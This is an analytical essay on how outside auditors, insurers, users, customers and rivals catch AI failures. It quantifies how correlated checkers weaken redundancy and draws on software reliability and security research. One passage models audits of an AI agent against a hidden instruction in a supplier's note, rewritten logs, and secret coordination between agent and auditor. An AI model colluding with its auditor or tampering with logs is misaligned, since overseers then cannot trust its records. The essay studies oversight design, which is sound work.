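# Independent auditors, insurers, users and firms as safeguards against AI failures

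## What independent checkers of AI systems are and what they can do

An independent checker of an AI system is a person or organisation outside the control of the system's developer, the company that builds and trains the underlying model. A checker can test the system, challenge the developer's claims about it, expose its failures, or refuse to use or support it. Auditors are the familiar example, but insurers can also do some of this work, as can the hospitals and banks that buy AI products, the staff who use them, the cloud companies that sell computing power to developers, and members of the public who live with the results. Other fields have long relied on such outsiders. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues argued that policy on algorithms had neglected those fields' lessons, notably how to let third parties participate effectively.

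### One misread drug name

Suppose that 200 hospitals use the same AI model to turn doctors' dictation into notes and prescriptions. The model handles ordinary drugs well, but when a doctor dictates one rare drug for a metabolic disorder, it writes a common blood-pressure tablet with a similar name. Each hospital prescribes the rare drug about twice a year, so the model makes about 400 wrong entries a year, but no hospital sees more than a couple of them.

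If only the developer looks for faults, this can go on for years even if everyone is honest. The company's engineers tested the model on thousands of recordings, but none of them mentioned the rare drug. Most doctors who notice the wrong name just correct it. A few complain, but the support staff get one complaint in March and another from a different hospital in July, and file both under "unclear audio". If somebody does spot the pattern, the company itself decides whether it is serious enough to tell customers about.

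An auditor with access to the model could run every name in the national drug register through it, in several accents, and find the problem within a week, perhaps before any patient takes the wrong tablet. Depending on her contract, she may then be free to publish her findings or may only be able to report them to the developer.

The hospitals' malpractice insurer discovers the problem through claims, after three patients have been harmed. Its claims staff notice that three settlements in one year involve the same two drugs. At renewal, the insurer demands that a person confirm every rare prescription, raises the premium, or adds an exclusion (a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover).

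Suppose an AI system produces 400 faulty prescriptions and a pharmacist sees one of them. He notices that it doesn't fit the patient's history, phones the doctor and declines to dispense it. He has stopped that failure completely, without needing to know anything about AI. But this does nothing about the other 399 unless he tells someone who collects such reports.

Finally, a rival supplier that wants the hospital's contract runs its own product on a sample of old dictation, and the two outputs differ in one word. The rival has a strong incentive to tell the hospital, though also some incentive to exaggerate the problem. The hospital can also switch to the rival's product. But if both products use the same underlying model, their outputs match and the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

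The hospitals are fictional, but the real products that do this job, called AI scribes, make such mistakes. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario examined scribes from 20 vendors that the province had approved for its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that all 20 had some problem with accuracy or completeness, that 12 recorded information incorrectly, and that the mistakes included wrong names for prescription drugs. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported that the patient body Healthwatch found scribes in England getting drugs and diagnoses wrong, that 27 were in use, and that regulators treated none of them as a medical device. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical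 record*, described a patient who herself noticed, in a medical letter, drug use that the scribe had invented.

Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the Ontario tests covered AI scribes from 2024, and that clinicians are expected to review the notes in every serious deployment. He may well be right about the age of the models. But in relying on clinicians' review, he assumes that a second checker catches what the first missed, and that assumption needs evidence.

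### Faults, failures and independence

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out definitions that engineers still use. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error, and it is dormant until it produces one. In the hospitals, the model's trouble with the drug name is a dormant fault until a doctor dictates that name. The wrong word in the draft is an error. If the doctor corrects it before signing, it does not cause a failure in the patient's record.

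For AI, it helps to define a fault a little more broadly, as a defect in a system or in how people run it, whether or not it has yet done harm. A failure occurs when a fault produces wrong or harmful behaviour in use. An auditor can look for faults before they cause failures, while an insurer's claims staff and most patients encounter only failures.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that complex systems often fail because components that each work to specification interact in a way nobody anticipated. For example, the model might write an approved abbreviation that the pharmacy's software expands into a different drug. An auditor who examines only the model will find nothing wrong, but a pharmacist might notice the error because they work where the two systems meet.

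Redundancy means having more than one checker able to catch the same fault, so that if one misses it, another may find it. Containment means keeping a failure where it began, so that it does not harm other users or other deployers (the organisations that put the model into use). In nuclear safety, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses "containment" for the structures and methods that prevent or control the release of radioactive material. Observability is the degree to which people outside the developer can learn that a failure has happened.

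The main threat to redundancy is common-cause failure, in which several parts or checkers fail together for one shared reason. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists vibration, contamination and bad maintenance as typical shared causes in machinery, and notes that the parts are usually identical. Such failures turn a set of backups into a single point of failure. The IAEA adds that a broken backup may go unnoticed until it is tested, or until the main system fails and the backup is needed. Human checkers can also lapse unnoticed. From outside, a pharmacy whose staff have stopped comparing prescriptions with patients' histories looks much like one that never receives a bad prescription.

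That leaves independence, which is harder to pin down than it looks. Professional codes treat it as a yes-or-no matter of money and relationships. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade it from 0 to 3 on three scales instead:

- P, for principal, measures who controls the auditor. It runs from self-review up to an auditor whom someone other than the audited company appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access.
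- S, for substrate, measures how far the auditor's own AI tools share a model, software or safeguards with the system under audit.
- E, for evidence, measures who could have altered the records without anyone noticing.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, g = min(P, S, E). For example, an outside firm might be paid by the developer (P = 2), use the developer's own model to mark the test results (S = 0) and read logs the developer keeps (E = 1). Its grade is 0, even though its name and staff are entirely separate from the developer's. A pharmacist who rereads a prescription by eye shares none of the model's components and would get the top grade for S.

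Taking the minimum is a strict rule, and a reader could reasonably prefer another. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that a high grade doesn't measure whether the auditor asked good questions, and that a bad audit with a high grade yields only "well-attested irrelevance". They also show that trustworthy records can be incomplete, citing a register of 3,413 public web addresses whose keepers had to exclude 82 because the reading may have stopped partway. A valid digital signature on such a reading may cover only a fragment of the page.

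### Four powers and who holds them

Independent checkers can test a system for faults by giving it inputs or examining its workings. They can challenge a claim or an output by disputing it and demanding an answer. They can expose a failure by telling people outside the developer what went wrong. They can also refuse the developer or deployer something it wants, such as a purchase, a signature, insurance cover or computing power.

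| Checker | Powers | What it can see | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Test, challenge; expose if the contract allows | The model and internal records, as far as the developer permits | Before release, or at set intervals |
| Insurer | Challenge, through price and conditions; refuse cover | Application forms, claims, sometimes monitoring data | At renewal and after a claim |
| User, such as a doctor or pharmacist | Challenge, expose, refuse one output | One case at a time, in detail | During use |
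| Customer, such as a hospital | All four, within its own walls | Its own cases and contracts | At purchase, at renewal, after an incident |
| Supplier to the developer, such as a cloud company | Challenge, refuse service | Computing use and breaches of contract, little of the model's behaviour | When a breach or dispute arises |
| Rival supplier | Test the product on sale, expose | Outputs that any customer could see | While competing for a contract |
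| Affected third party, such as a patient | Challenge, expose | Their own records and their own injury | After the failure, if they learn of it |

Most of these powers are weaker in practice than on paper. Developers decide which auditors get access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

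Insurers have more tools than the table lists. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) includes deductibles, premiums set for each client, monitoring, safety conditions, coaching, and the refusal of claims when a client has broken the terms. (Trout works for a company that insures AI.) But insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care, so it can raise or lower risk overall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how losses from AI are spread across cyber, professional and general liability policies, so managers cannot tell which claims AI caused. This makes it hard for insurers to connect related claims, as the insurer in the hospital example did with three settlements.

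Users see an AI system up close, but each sees only a small part of what it does. Their confusion and their sense that something is off can be direct signs of harm, according to *AISPA* (2026), but someone has to collect these impressions before they show a pattern. Organizations that buy AI systems can do more. In a worked example of a hospital that uses AI to read head scans, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the staff who check legal compliance the option of ordering the system's retraining or withdrawal. It also lists dependence on the vendor among the constraints on the hospital's oversight. A hospital with no other way to get its scans read will hesitate to order retraining or withdrawal.

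Independent checkers differ from backup copies of an AI system. If a hospital runs the same model on two servers, one can take over when the other fails, but if the model misreads a drug name, both servers will misread it. A separate organisation has its own staff, its own records and its own money at risk, so it may look where the developer did not. Unlike a server, it may also have its own reasons to keep quiet. If the auditor, the hospital and the insurer all screen notes with the same model, their correlation of misses (how far they tend to overlook the same faults) could be high even if they are legally separate.

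Most of the powers in the table are also powers to warn. Stop authority, the power to prevent or halt a deployment, is much rarer. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that independent evaluators of the leading AI developers can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but no power to halt. As of October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues, three of whom work on tools for reviewing decisions, knew of no leading laboratory that had described who outside the company had stop authority. In the example, the pharmacist can stop one prescription and the hospital can stop its own use of the model, but only the developer can stop the model in all 200 hospitals.

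### Three claims and what would count against them

People who favour outside checking tend to treat three separate claims as if they were the same, but evidence for one may not support another.

The argument for redundancy is that independent checkers catch faults the developer misses. Small-scale evidence supports this. In a crossover study by Ong and colleagues, cited in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a language model and a physician together detected more medication errors than either did alone. But checkers also make mistakes. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* reports that dispensing error rates can exceed 1% in both community and hospital pharmacies. The argument would fail if outsiders mostly rediscovered what the developer already knew, if a fourth checker found nothing the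 other three missed, or if each checker was less careful because the others were there.

According to the containment claim, a failure stays local when many separate organisations choose, configure and can abandon their own systems. The claim fails if every deployer is hit at once, as all 200 hospitals are, if the alternatives share the fault, or if the harm is done before deployers can switch. There is already reason to doubt the claim. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, warn that interactions between AI agents from different organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) concludes that using more models from more providers does not address the main driver of correlated failures among language-model agents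 in financial markets.

However, sharing one system is not obviously a disaster. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the quick analogy with a single crop that one disease can wipe out, and doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes the same people more likely to lose out everywhere. In the hospital example, a shared model even has an advantage, because one correction fixes all 200 sites.

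The observability claim is that outsiders reveal failures that would otherwise stay hidden. It would look weak if developers themselves had disclosed nearly all known failures, or if outsiders noticed many failures but their reports never reached anyone able to connect them. The pharmacist's phone call helps here only if someone records it. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) describes one attempt to keep such records. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, has opened its reporting network to AI errors, so that a report from one hospital can in principle be matched with a similar one from another.

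Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims, and each has limits. Probability theory gives the exact value of a second checker, but only once someone has measured how often both checkers miss the same fault. Incentive theory predicts what an auditor with certain motives would do, but real auditors have other motives as well. Experimenters can measure shared mistakes, or vary who pays the checker, on tasks small enough to repeat, though it is unclear how far the results carry over to a real audit. Inspection reports describe what inspectors found where they were allowed to look, and seldom show whether the company would have fixed it anyway. Incident records include only failures that somebody noticed and recorded. If developers keep their own discoveries private, these records will overstate how often outsiders notice failures first. Outages and bans come closest to a natural test of containment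 because one can observe who keeps working, but a dead service is far easier to notice than a wrong drug name. Insurance policies and claims are useful evidence because insurers risk money on their judgements, but an insurer may exclude a risk simply because it cannot price it, and claims can take years to settle.

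## The arithmetic of several checkers

Suppose two checkers each miss one fault in ten. Multiplying the rates correctly predicts that one fault in a hundred gets past both only if a miss by one checker doesn't change the chance that the other will miss the same fault. Usually it does, and the size of that change can matter more than the number of checkers.

### When both miss

Give each checker a score of 1 for a fault it misses and 0 for a fault it catches. If checker A misses a fraction pA of faults, its average score is pA and the standard deviation of its score is √(pA(1−pA)). The same goes for checker B. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so the average of the product is the chance of a joint miss. The covariance of the scores is that chance minus pA·pB, and the correlation of misses, ρ, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Rearranging gives

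P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

The first term is the share of faults that would escape if the checkers were independent. The second is the share added by their tendency to miss the same faults. If each misses 10% of faults, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ. At ρ = 0, 1% of faults escape. At ρ = 0.44, about 5% do, and at ρ = 1, 10% do, so the second checker adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the formula to an AI system and the AI that audits it, and they derive the value of 0.44 from a panel of nine AI judges.

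At ρ = 0.44, the second checker catches 90% of all faults but only about half of those the first one missed. The second checker is needed only for those missed faults, so its overall success rate is a poor measure of what it adds.

Correlations are also easy to misread when one checker is weaker than the other. If A misses 10% of faults and B misses 30%, they can't both miss more than 10%, so ρ can't exceed about 0.51. A correlation of 0.5 therefore means that B misses nearly everything A misses and is almost useless as a backup.

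Checkers' errors can be perfectly correlated. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue pipeline with two verification paths that imported the same set of constants. The researchers had guessed the meaning of the catalogue's status codes from the data, and had misread the codes for docking and attachment as describing where an object was. No input could make the two paths disagree about a code, so comparing them again would not have revealed the mistake. The researchers made a second pass only because the results "felt thin". They found the errors by going back to the source's own description of its data, which included a page defining every code.

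### How many checkers a panel is worth

Now take n checkers with the same miss rate p and the same correlation ρ between every pair, and average their scores. For independent checkers the variance of the average is p(1−p)/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n−1)ρ, because each checker shares some of its variation with the n−1 others. The number of independent checkers whose average would have the same variance is

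effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

Survey statisticians use this correction when they interview several people from one village, whose answers tend to be alike. As n grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, which also limits how far an insurer can spread its risk by selling more policies.

| Checkers in place | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
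| 5 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 4 | 2.3 |

When the correlation between checkers (ρ) is 0.44, going from nine checkers to a hundred adds the equivalent of about a quarter of an independent checker. Five checkers with a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than any number with a correlation of 0.44.

The effective number describes the information in an average, which suits a panel that gives scores, but it doesn't give the chance that every checker misses a fault. Two independent checkers who each miss 10% of faults would together let 1% through. Nine correlated checkers with an effective number of two might let through slightly less than 1%, or nearly 5%, depending on why their misses are correlated.

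### A shared cause

One reason is that a single cause defeats all the checkers at once. Reliability engineers usually handle this with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. In this model, β is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause and affect every component at the same time. A component's failure rate λ is then the sum of an independent part, (1−β)λ, and a common-cause part, βλ.

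Applied to checkers, the model puts a floor under the number of faults that escape. Suppose each checker misses 10% of faults and β is 0.46, the value that Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate from the same panel of judges. Then 4.6% of faults defeat everyone for a shared reason. If that doesn't happen, each checker independently misses about 5.6%. The chance that a fault gets past k checkers is

P(all miss) = 0.046 + 0.954 × 0.056^k

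In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, one checker lets through 10% of failures, two let through 4.9%, three 4.65% and nine 4.64%, so adding more checkers of the same sort after the third achieves almost nothing. Adding one outsider whose misses were independent of the developer's would cut the 10% to 1%, though Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that nobody can buy such an outsider. An auditor using another vendor's AI cuts it to 4.9%, and one that also uses a rule-based program to verify the important checks cuts it to 1.4%.

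Engineers rarely have enough failure data to measure beta, so they often estimate it from checklists. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes one from the safety standard IEC 61508, with 37 questions on topics such as separation, training and procedures. The answers give a beta of 0.5% to 5% for the logic units of a safety system and 1% to 10% for its sensors and valves. Critics find many of the questions ambiguous and the scores rather arbitrary. Still, an older checklist by Humphreys gives a beta of only 30% to a system with the worst mark in every category, well below the 46% for the AI judges.

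Rausand and Lundteigen also separate the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, which is what several components have in common that exposes them to that cause. Their coupling factors include the same design, software, staff, procedures and location. A similar list for AI checkers would include the same underlying model, the same public test questions and the same documents from the developer. Removing a coupling factor helps even if nobody knows what the next root cause will be.

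This matters for plans that use several layers of oversight. In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) propose four layers for AI in finance: modules beside each model, firm-level controls, agents run by regulators, and independent auditors. They want the components to differ, and they warn that finance depends heavily on models from a limited set of vendors. If a bank's module and its regulator's agent both run on the same model, the four layers have a coupling factor that an organisation chart would not show.

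### Hard cases

Checkers that share nothing can still miss the same faults, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) analyzes this effect in programs that separate teams write to one specification. For each input x, it defines θ(x) as the proportion of all possible programs that would fail on x. Later writers call θ the difficulty function.

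On any particular input, two programs written independently both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall chance of a joint failure, average this over the inputs that occur in use. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the two failure rates gives only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They gave the example of two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. This happens because the coins are tossed under the same condition each time, even though neither affects the other.

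The gap is small for the coins because the conditions are nearly alike. For checkers, suppose that 90 faults in 100 are ordinary and each checker misses 5% of them, while 10 are hard and each checker misses 55% of them, so each misses 10% overall. Two checkers who have never met and have different tools and training will both miss 3.25% of the faults, more than three times the 1% we get by multiplying their overall miss rates. Their misses have a correlation of 0.25, entirely because some faults are harder to catch than others.

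Assuming independence can be much more misleading when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which every program handles the input that makes up 99% of use, and the programs differ only on four rare inputs. A typical program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but they actually do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. Eckhardt and Lee made a similar comparison for programs that vote by majority, using a distribution of difficulty they considered plausible. They needed 17 programs to get the failure rate below one in a billion, whereas the independence assumption predicted that five would be enough. John Knight and Nancy Leveson soon found in an experiment that separately written programs failed together more often than they would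 if their failures were independent.

But a case that is hard for one kind of checker may be easy for another. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) gives each development method its own difficulty function. The extra term in the formula is then the covariance of the two functions, which can be negative. In theory, then, two checkers with opposite weaknesses can fail together less often than independent ones. For example, an automated test might be good at running through thousands of rare drug names but very bad at noticing that a prescription doesn't suit the patient, while a pharmacist might be the reverse.

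Littlewood and Miller showed that when only one version has to succeed, it is best to spread the versions evenly over the available methods, provided the methods are equally good. With three methods and five versions, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that a second method may fail on quite different inputs and still be so unreliable that two versions built by the better method would be safer than one built by each.

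Usually, nobody knows the whole difficulty function. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* partly solves this problem for a safety system with two channels, one containing software and the other only hardware. Engineers can set a cautious upper limit on joint failures if they know the software's overall failure rate and how difficulty varies for the hardware. A similar method might work for AI audits if one checker is simple enough to understand well.

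Whether a regulator should pay for more checkers depends partly on whether correlation comes from a shared cause or from hard cases. Two models of a panel illustrate this, both with a 10% miss rate and a correlation of 0.44. Under the shared-cause model, nine checkers still let through 4.64% of faults. Under a model in which difficulty varies smoothly, three checkers let through 3.20% and nine let through 0.94%, so adding checkers keeps helping, though slowly. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, with pointing out that the two models can't be distinguished using data on pairs of checkers. Distinguishing them requires data on panels of at least three. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that a single correlation number could capture these patterns, so they used a function instead.

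### An audit model with assumed inputs

Ghanem and Al-Bander use the shared-cause model to put numbers on their three scales of independence: control, shared technology and evidence. Their example is an AI agent that matches purchase orders, invoices and delivery records. They calculate how often an audit would find and report a fault that the agent had missed by multiplying the chance that the auditor catches the fault, the chance that it reports what it catches, and a factor that is 1 if the fault leaves any trace in the evidence and 0 if it doesn't.

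| Audit | Hidden instruction in a supplier's note | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination between agent and auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model, provider's logs | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, developer's model family, tamper-evident records | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different technology, tamper-evident records | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
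| Outside firm, different technology, tamper-evident records | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, different technology, provider's logs | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Hiring an outside firm that uses the developer's model family barely helps with the hidden instruction, because whatever fooled the agent will probably fool the auditor too. An internal team with different technology does about six times as well. Even a regulator-appointed auditor finds none of the problems in the last two columns if somebody could have changed the logs.

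These percentages are calculated from inputs that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed rather than measured. They assumed that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses are shared, compared with 5% for the most independent technology, and that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, compared with 90% for an outside firm. When they varied the same-family share and the internal team's reporting rate over a plausible range, the 5.9% moved between 2.0% and 15.7%. If the rule-based program gets credit only for faults it can check, the outside firm's worst result falls from 77.3% to 45.8%. The zeros depend on the assumption that certain faults leave no usable trace in ordinary logs, not on these inputs.

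The model also leaves out anything the human auditors might find by themselves. The 5.9% is what a second AI agent contributes when a human team relays the agent's findings, so quoting it as the success rate of internal audits would be unfair.

The ranking is more robust than the percentages. On the less generous reading, the internal team with different technology still scores 30.6% at worst, against 8.9% for the outside firm that uses the developer's model family. But the ranking also depends on assumptions, mainly that sharing a model means sharing most of its blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting known faults in test agents to find out how far that is true.

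### The cost of vetoes

Their model counts missed faults but not false alarms, so, as they acknowledge, it always implies that more auditing is better. False alarms matter most when checkers have the authority to order a stop. The numbers in this example and the next are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

If five independent checkers examine each release of a model and each wrongly objects to 5% of sound releases, a sound release gets past all five with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. When any one checker can stop a release, the other 23% of sound releases are stopped. Requiring two objections lowers that figure to about 2%.

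The drawback is that a lone checker who finds a real fault can no longer stop the release. How much this matters depends on how hard the fault is to find.

| | One objection stops a release | Two objections needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound releases stopped | 23% | 2% |
| Faulty releases let through, each checker independently missing 10% | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| Faulty releases let through, each checker independently missing 50% | 3% | 19% |
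| Faulty releases let through, each checker missing 10%, with β = 0.46 | 4.6% | 4.6% |

Requiring a second objection, rather than acting on one, lets through almost no extra faults of the kind that most checkers find, but six times as many of the kind that only half find. It also weakens the main argument for having different kinds of checker, which is that one may notice something the others can't.

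In the last row, the voting rule makes no visible difference because all five checkers missed nearly everything that escapes. Rausand and Lundteigen note the same feature in machinery, where the common-cause term in the beta-factor model is constant whatever voting rule the channels use.

False alarms can be correlated as well. If all five checkers rely on one faulty test, they wrongly object to the same releases. If their false alarms always coincide, they stop 5% of sound releases, whether it takes one objection or two to stop a release. That is far below the 23% they would stop with independent false alarms when one objection is enough, but more than double the 2% when two are needed.

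Requiring a majority of checkers to object can make a fault more likely to be missed. If 60% of possible checkers would miss a fault, a majority vote among five independent checkers misses it 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single checker, and larger panels do worse still. If one objection were enough, the five would miss it only 8% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee proved more generally that when more than half of all programs fail on some inputs, adding programs to a majority vote can raise a software system's failure rate.

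A redundant checker can make the released products slightly worse on average. Suppose a first check passes 90 sound releases and one faulty one. A second checker misses the same fault and wrongly stops 5% of the sound releases. About 86 sound releases and the faulty one remain, so the faulty share rises from 1.10% to 1.16%. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite Toeda for the general result, which holds whenever a second check misses the same faults as the first and raises any false alarms.

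### How long a failure stays hidden

Checkers who watch a system in use may get many chances to notice a failure, so it is useful to measure how long they take. An observer with a 2% chance of noticing it on any given day takes 50 days on average, and has a 13% chance of not noticing it within 100 days. With twenty independent observers, the chance that at least one notices on a given day is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and the average wait falls to three days. If the failure were the misread drug name in the 200 hospitals, which causes about 400 wrong entries a year, there would be about 55 wrong entries in 50 days and about three in three days.

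The twenty observers take longer to notice a failure when their observations are correlated. If they depend on five shared error feeds, and everyone with the same feed notices on the same day, they take about ten days on average, the same as five independent observers. If they all watch one feed, the average is back to 50 days.

When some failures are harder to notice than others, judging observers by the failures they have already found makes them seem faster than they are. Suppose that half of all failures are conspicuous, with a 3.9% daily chance that a given observer notices, and half are obscure, with a 0.1% chance. The average is still 2%, but twenty independent observers would take about two days to find a conspicuous failure and about 50 to find an obscure one.

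All these times also assume that an observer who notices a failure reports it to someone who can act. If only one in five does, a lone observer takes 250 days on average to report a failure, and twenty independent observers take 13 days instead of three.

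## Why a checker would speak up or keep quiet

In the formulas above, each checker has a fixed miss rate. But real checkers know who else is checking and who pays them, so adding a checker can change what the others do.

### Landau's case for overlap and Sagan's reply

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau defended overlap between agencies, which public administrators often treat as waste. He began with a flight that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau attributed the reliability of airliners to this kind of redundancy.

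Landau borrowed part of his case from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had proved that unreliable parts can make up a reliable whole. Each added part divides the failure rate again, so safety grows much faster than cost. Landau also argued that overlap is how an organisation discovers its mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes him as writing that with the fewest possible parts, "error could not be detected", because there would be nothing to compare the results with. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) gives the example of rocket launches. The Pentagon was paying an average of over $400 million per launch, and learned that this was too much only when SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million.

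After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

First, a new safeguard can create a new way for everything to fail. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains this with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A plane with four engines is less likely to lose all its power than a plane with two, but it has twice as many engines that could catch fire and bring it down. Similarly, an extra guard might be working for terrorists, and an extra auditor with deep access to an AI model might leak it. Suppose each auditor independently misses a dangerous fault one time in ten, and giving each one access carries a 0.1% risk of an equally harmful leak. The total risk falls from 10.1% with one auditor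 to 1.2% with two and 0.4% with three, but a fourth raises it slightly and a fifth raises it to 0.5%.

Sagan's second reason is shirking, where people take less care because they believe that others will do the job. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, applied this to NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed after more than 100 people had reviewed it. The cause was apparently switches installed upside down. Norman suspected that having so many reviewers was part of the problem. He may be right, but a hundred diligent people working from the same wrong drawing would also have missed the mistake.

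The third is overcompensation, which means taking more risks because a backup exists. For example, a developer might cut its own testing once outside auditors arrive. This is most dangerous when the checkers are alike, because they tend to miss the same faults. If the developer and the auditor each miss 10% of faults independently, 1% escape both, and the developer would have to stop testing altogether before 10% escaped again. But if the auditor catches only half of what the developer misses, 10% escape once the developer's own miss rate rises to 20%.

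The effect of shirking depends on how much guards shirk, and Sagan had no data on that. In his illustration, one guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004) tried other assumptions in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. The table shows the resulting chance that at least one guard succeeds.

| Guards | Each addition costs everyone 15 points | Each addition costs everyone 15% of their effectiveness | Each addition costs everyone 5% of their effectiveness | Guards start at 10% and gain a fifth with each addition |
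|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 9 | 0% | 87% | almost 100% | 99% |

Bunn's reason for the last column was that guards at some American plants had said they would probably run from a real attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. With more colleagues, they might stand and fight. A lone auditor facing a developer's lawyers could feel similarly outmatched, and become willing to speak up when a second auditor reports the same fault.

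Bunn recommended using mock attacks to measure how the size of a guard force affects its performance. AI checkers could be tested in a similar way by planting faults and varying the number of checkers, although people who know they are being tested may shirk less than usual. Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. In the simulation, infiltrators made security fall as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration worse, while overcompensation did no damage by itself but left the system fragile. The simulation shows how the mechanisms could interact, but it doesn't measure how strong they are in any real guard force.

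Landau's argument works best when the checkers work separately, someone compares their results, and adding a checker creates little new risk. Sagan's applies when each checker can rely on the others or do serious harm alone. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, also considered the checkers' own goals. In his model, having several agencies can help a government whose goals they don't share, but it helps less if even one agency has goals similar to the government's. Several agencies can also do worse than one, because each leaves the work to the others.

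### The volunteer's dilemma

People can shirk without being lazy or acting in bad faith. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which people may fail to get a result they all want.

Suppose N people have noticed a fault and any of them could report it. Everyone gains U if at least one person reports it, and nothing if nobody does. Each person who reports also loses K, which is less than U. They all decide at the same time, without talking to each other.

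A person alone would report, since U − K is more than nothing. In a group, each would rather leave it to somebody else. If everyone reasons in the same way, the only stable outcome is for each to stay silent with some probability q that makes the two choices equally good:

U − K = U × (1 − q^(N−1))

The left side is the payoff from reporting, and the right side is the payoff from silence, which depends on at least one of the other N − 1 people reporting. Solving for q gives (K/U)^(1/(N−1)), so

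P(nobody reports) = q^N = (K/U)^(N/(N−1))

If reporting costs a tenth of what is at stake, the results are as follows.

| People who could report | Chance that each does | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 200 | 1.2% | 9.9% |

If ten people were each as willing to report as the two are, the chance that all of them stay silent would be one in ten billion. In this model, reducing the burden of reporting does far more to prevent silence than finding more people who could report. Cutting that burden from a tenth of the stake to a hundredth reduces the chance that ten people all stay silent from 7.7% to 0.6%.

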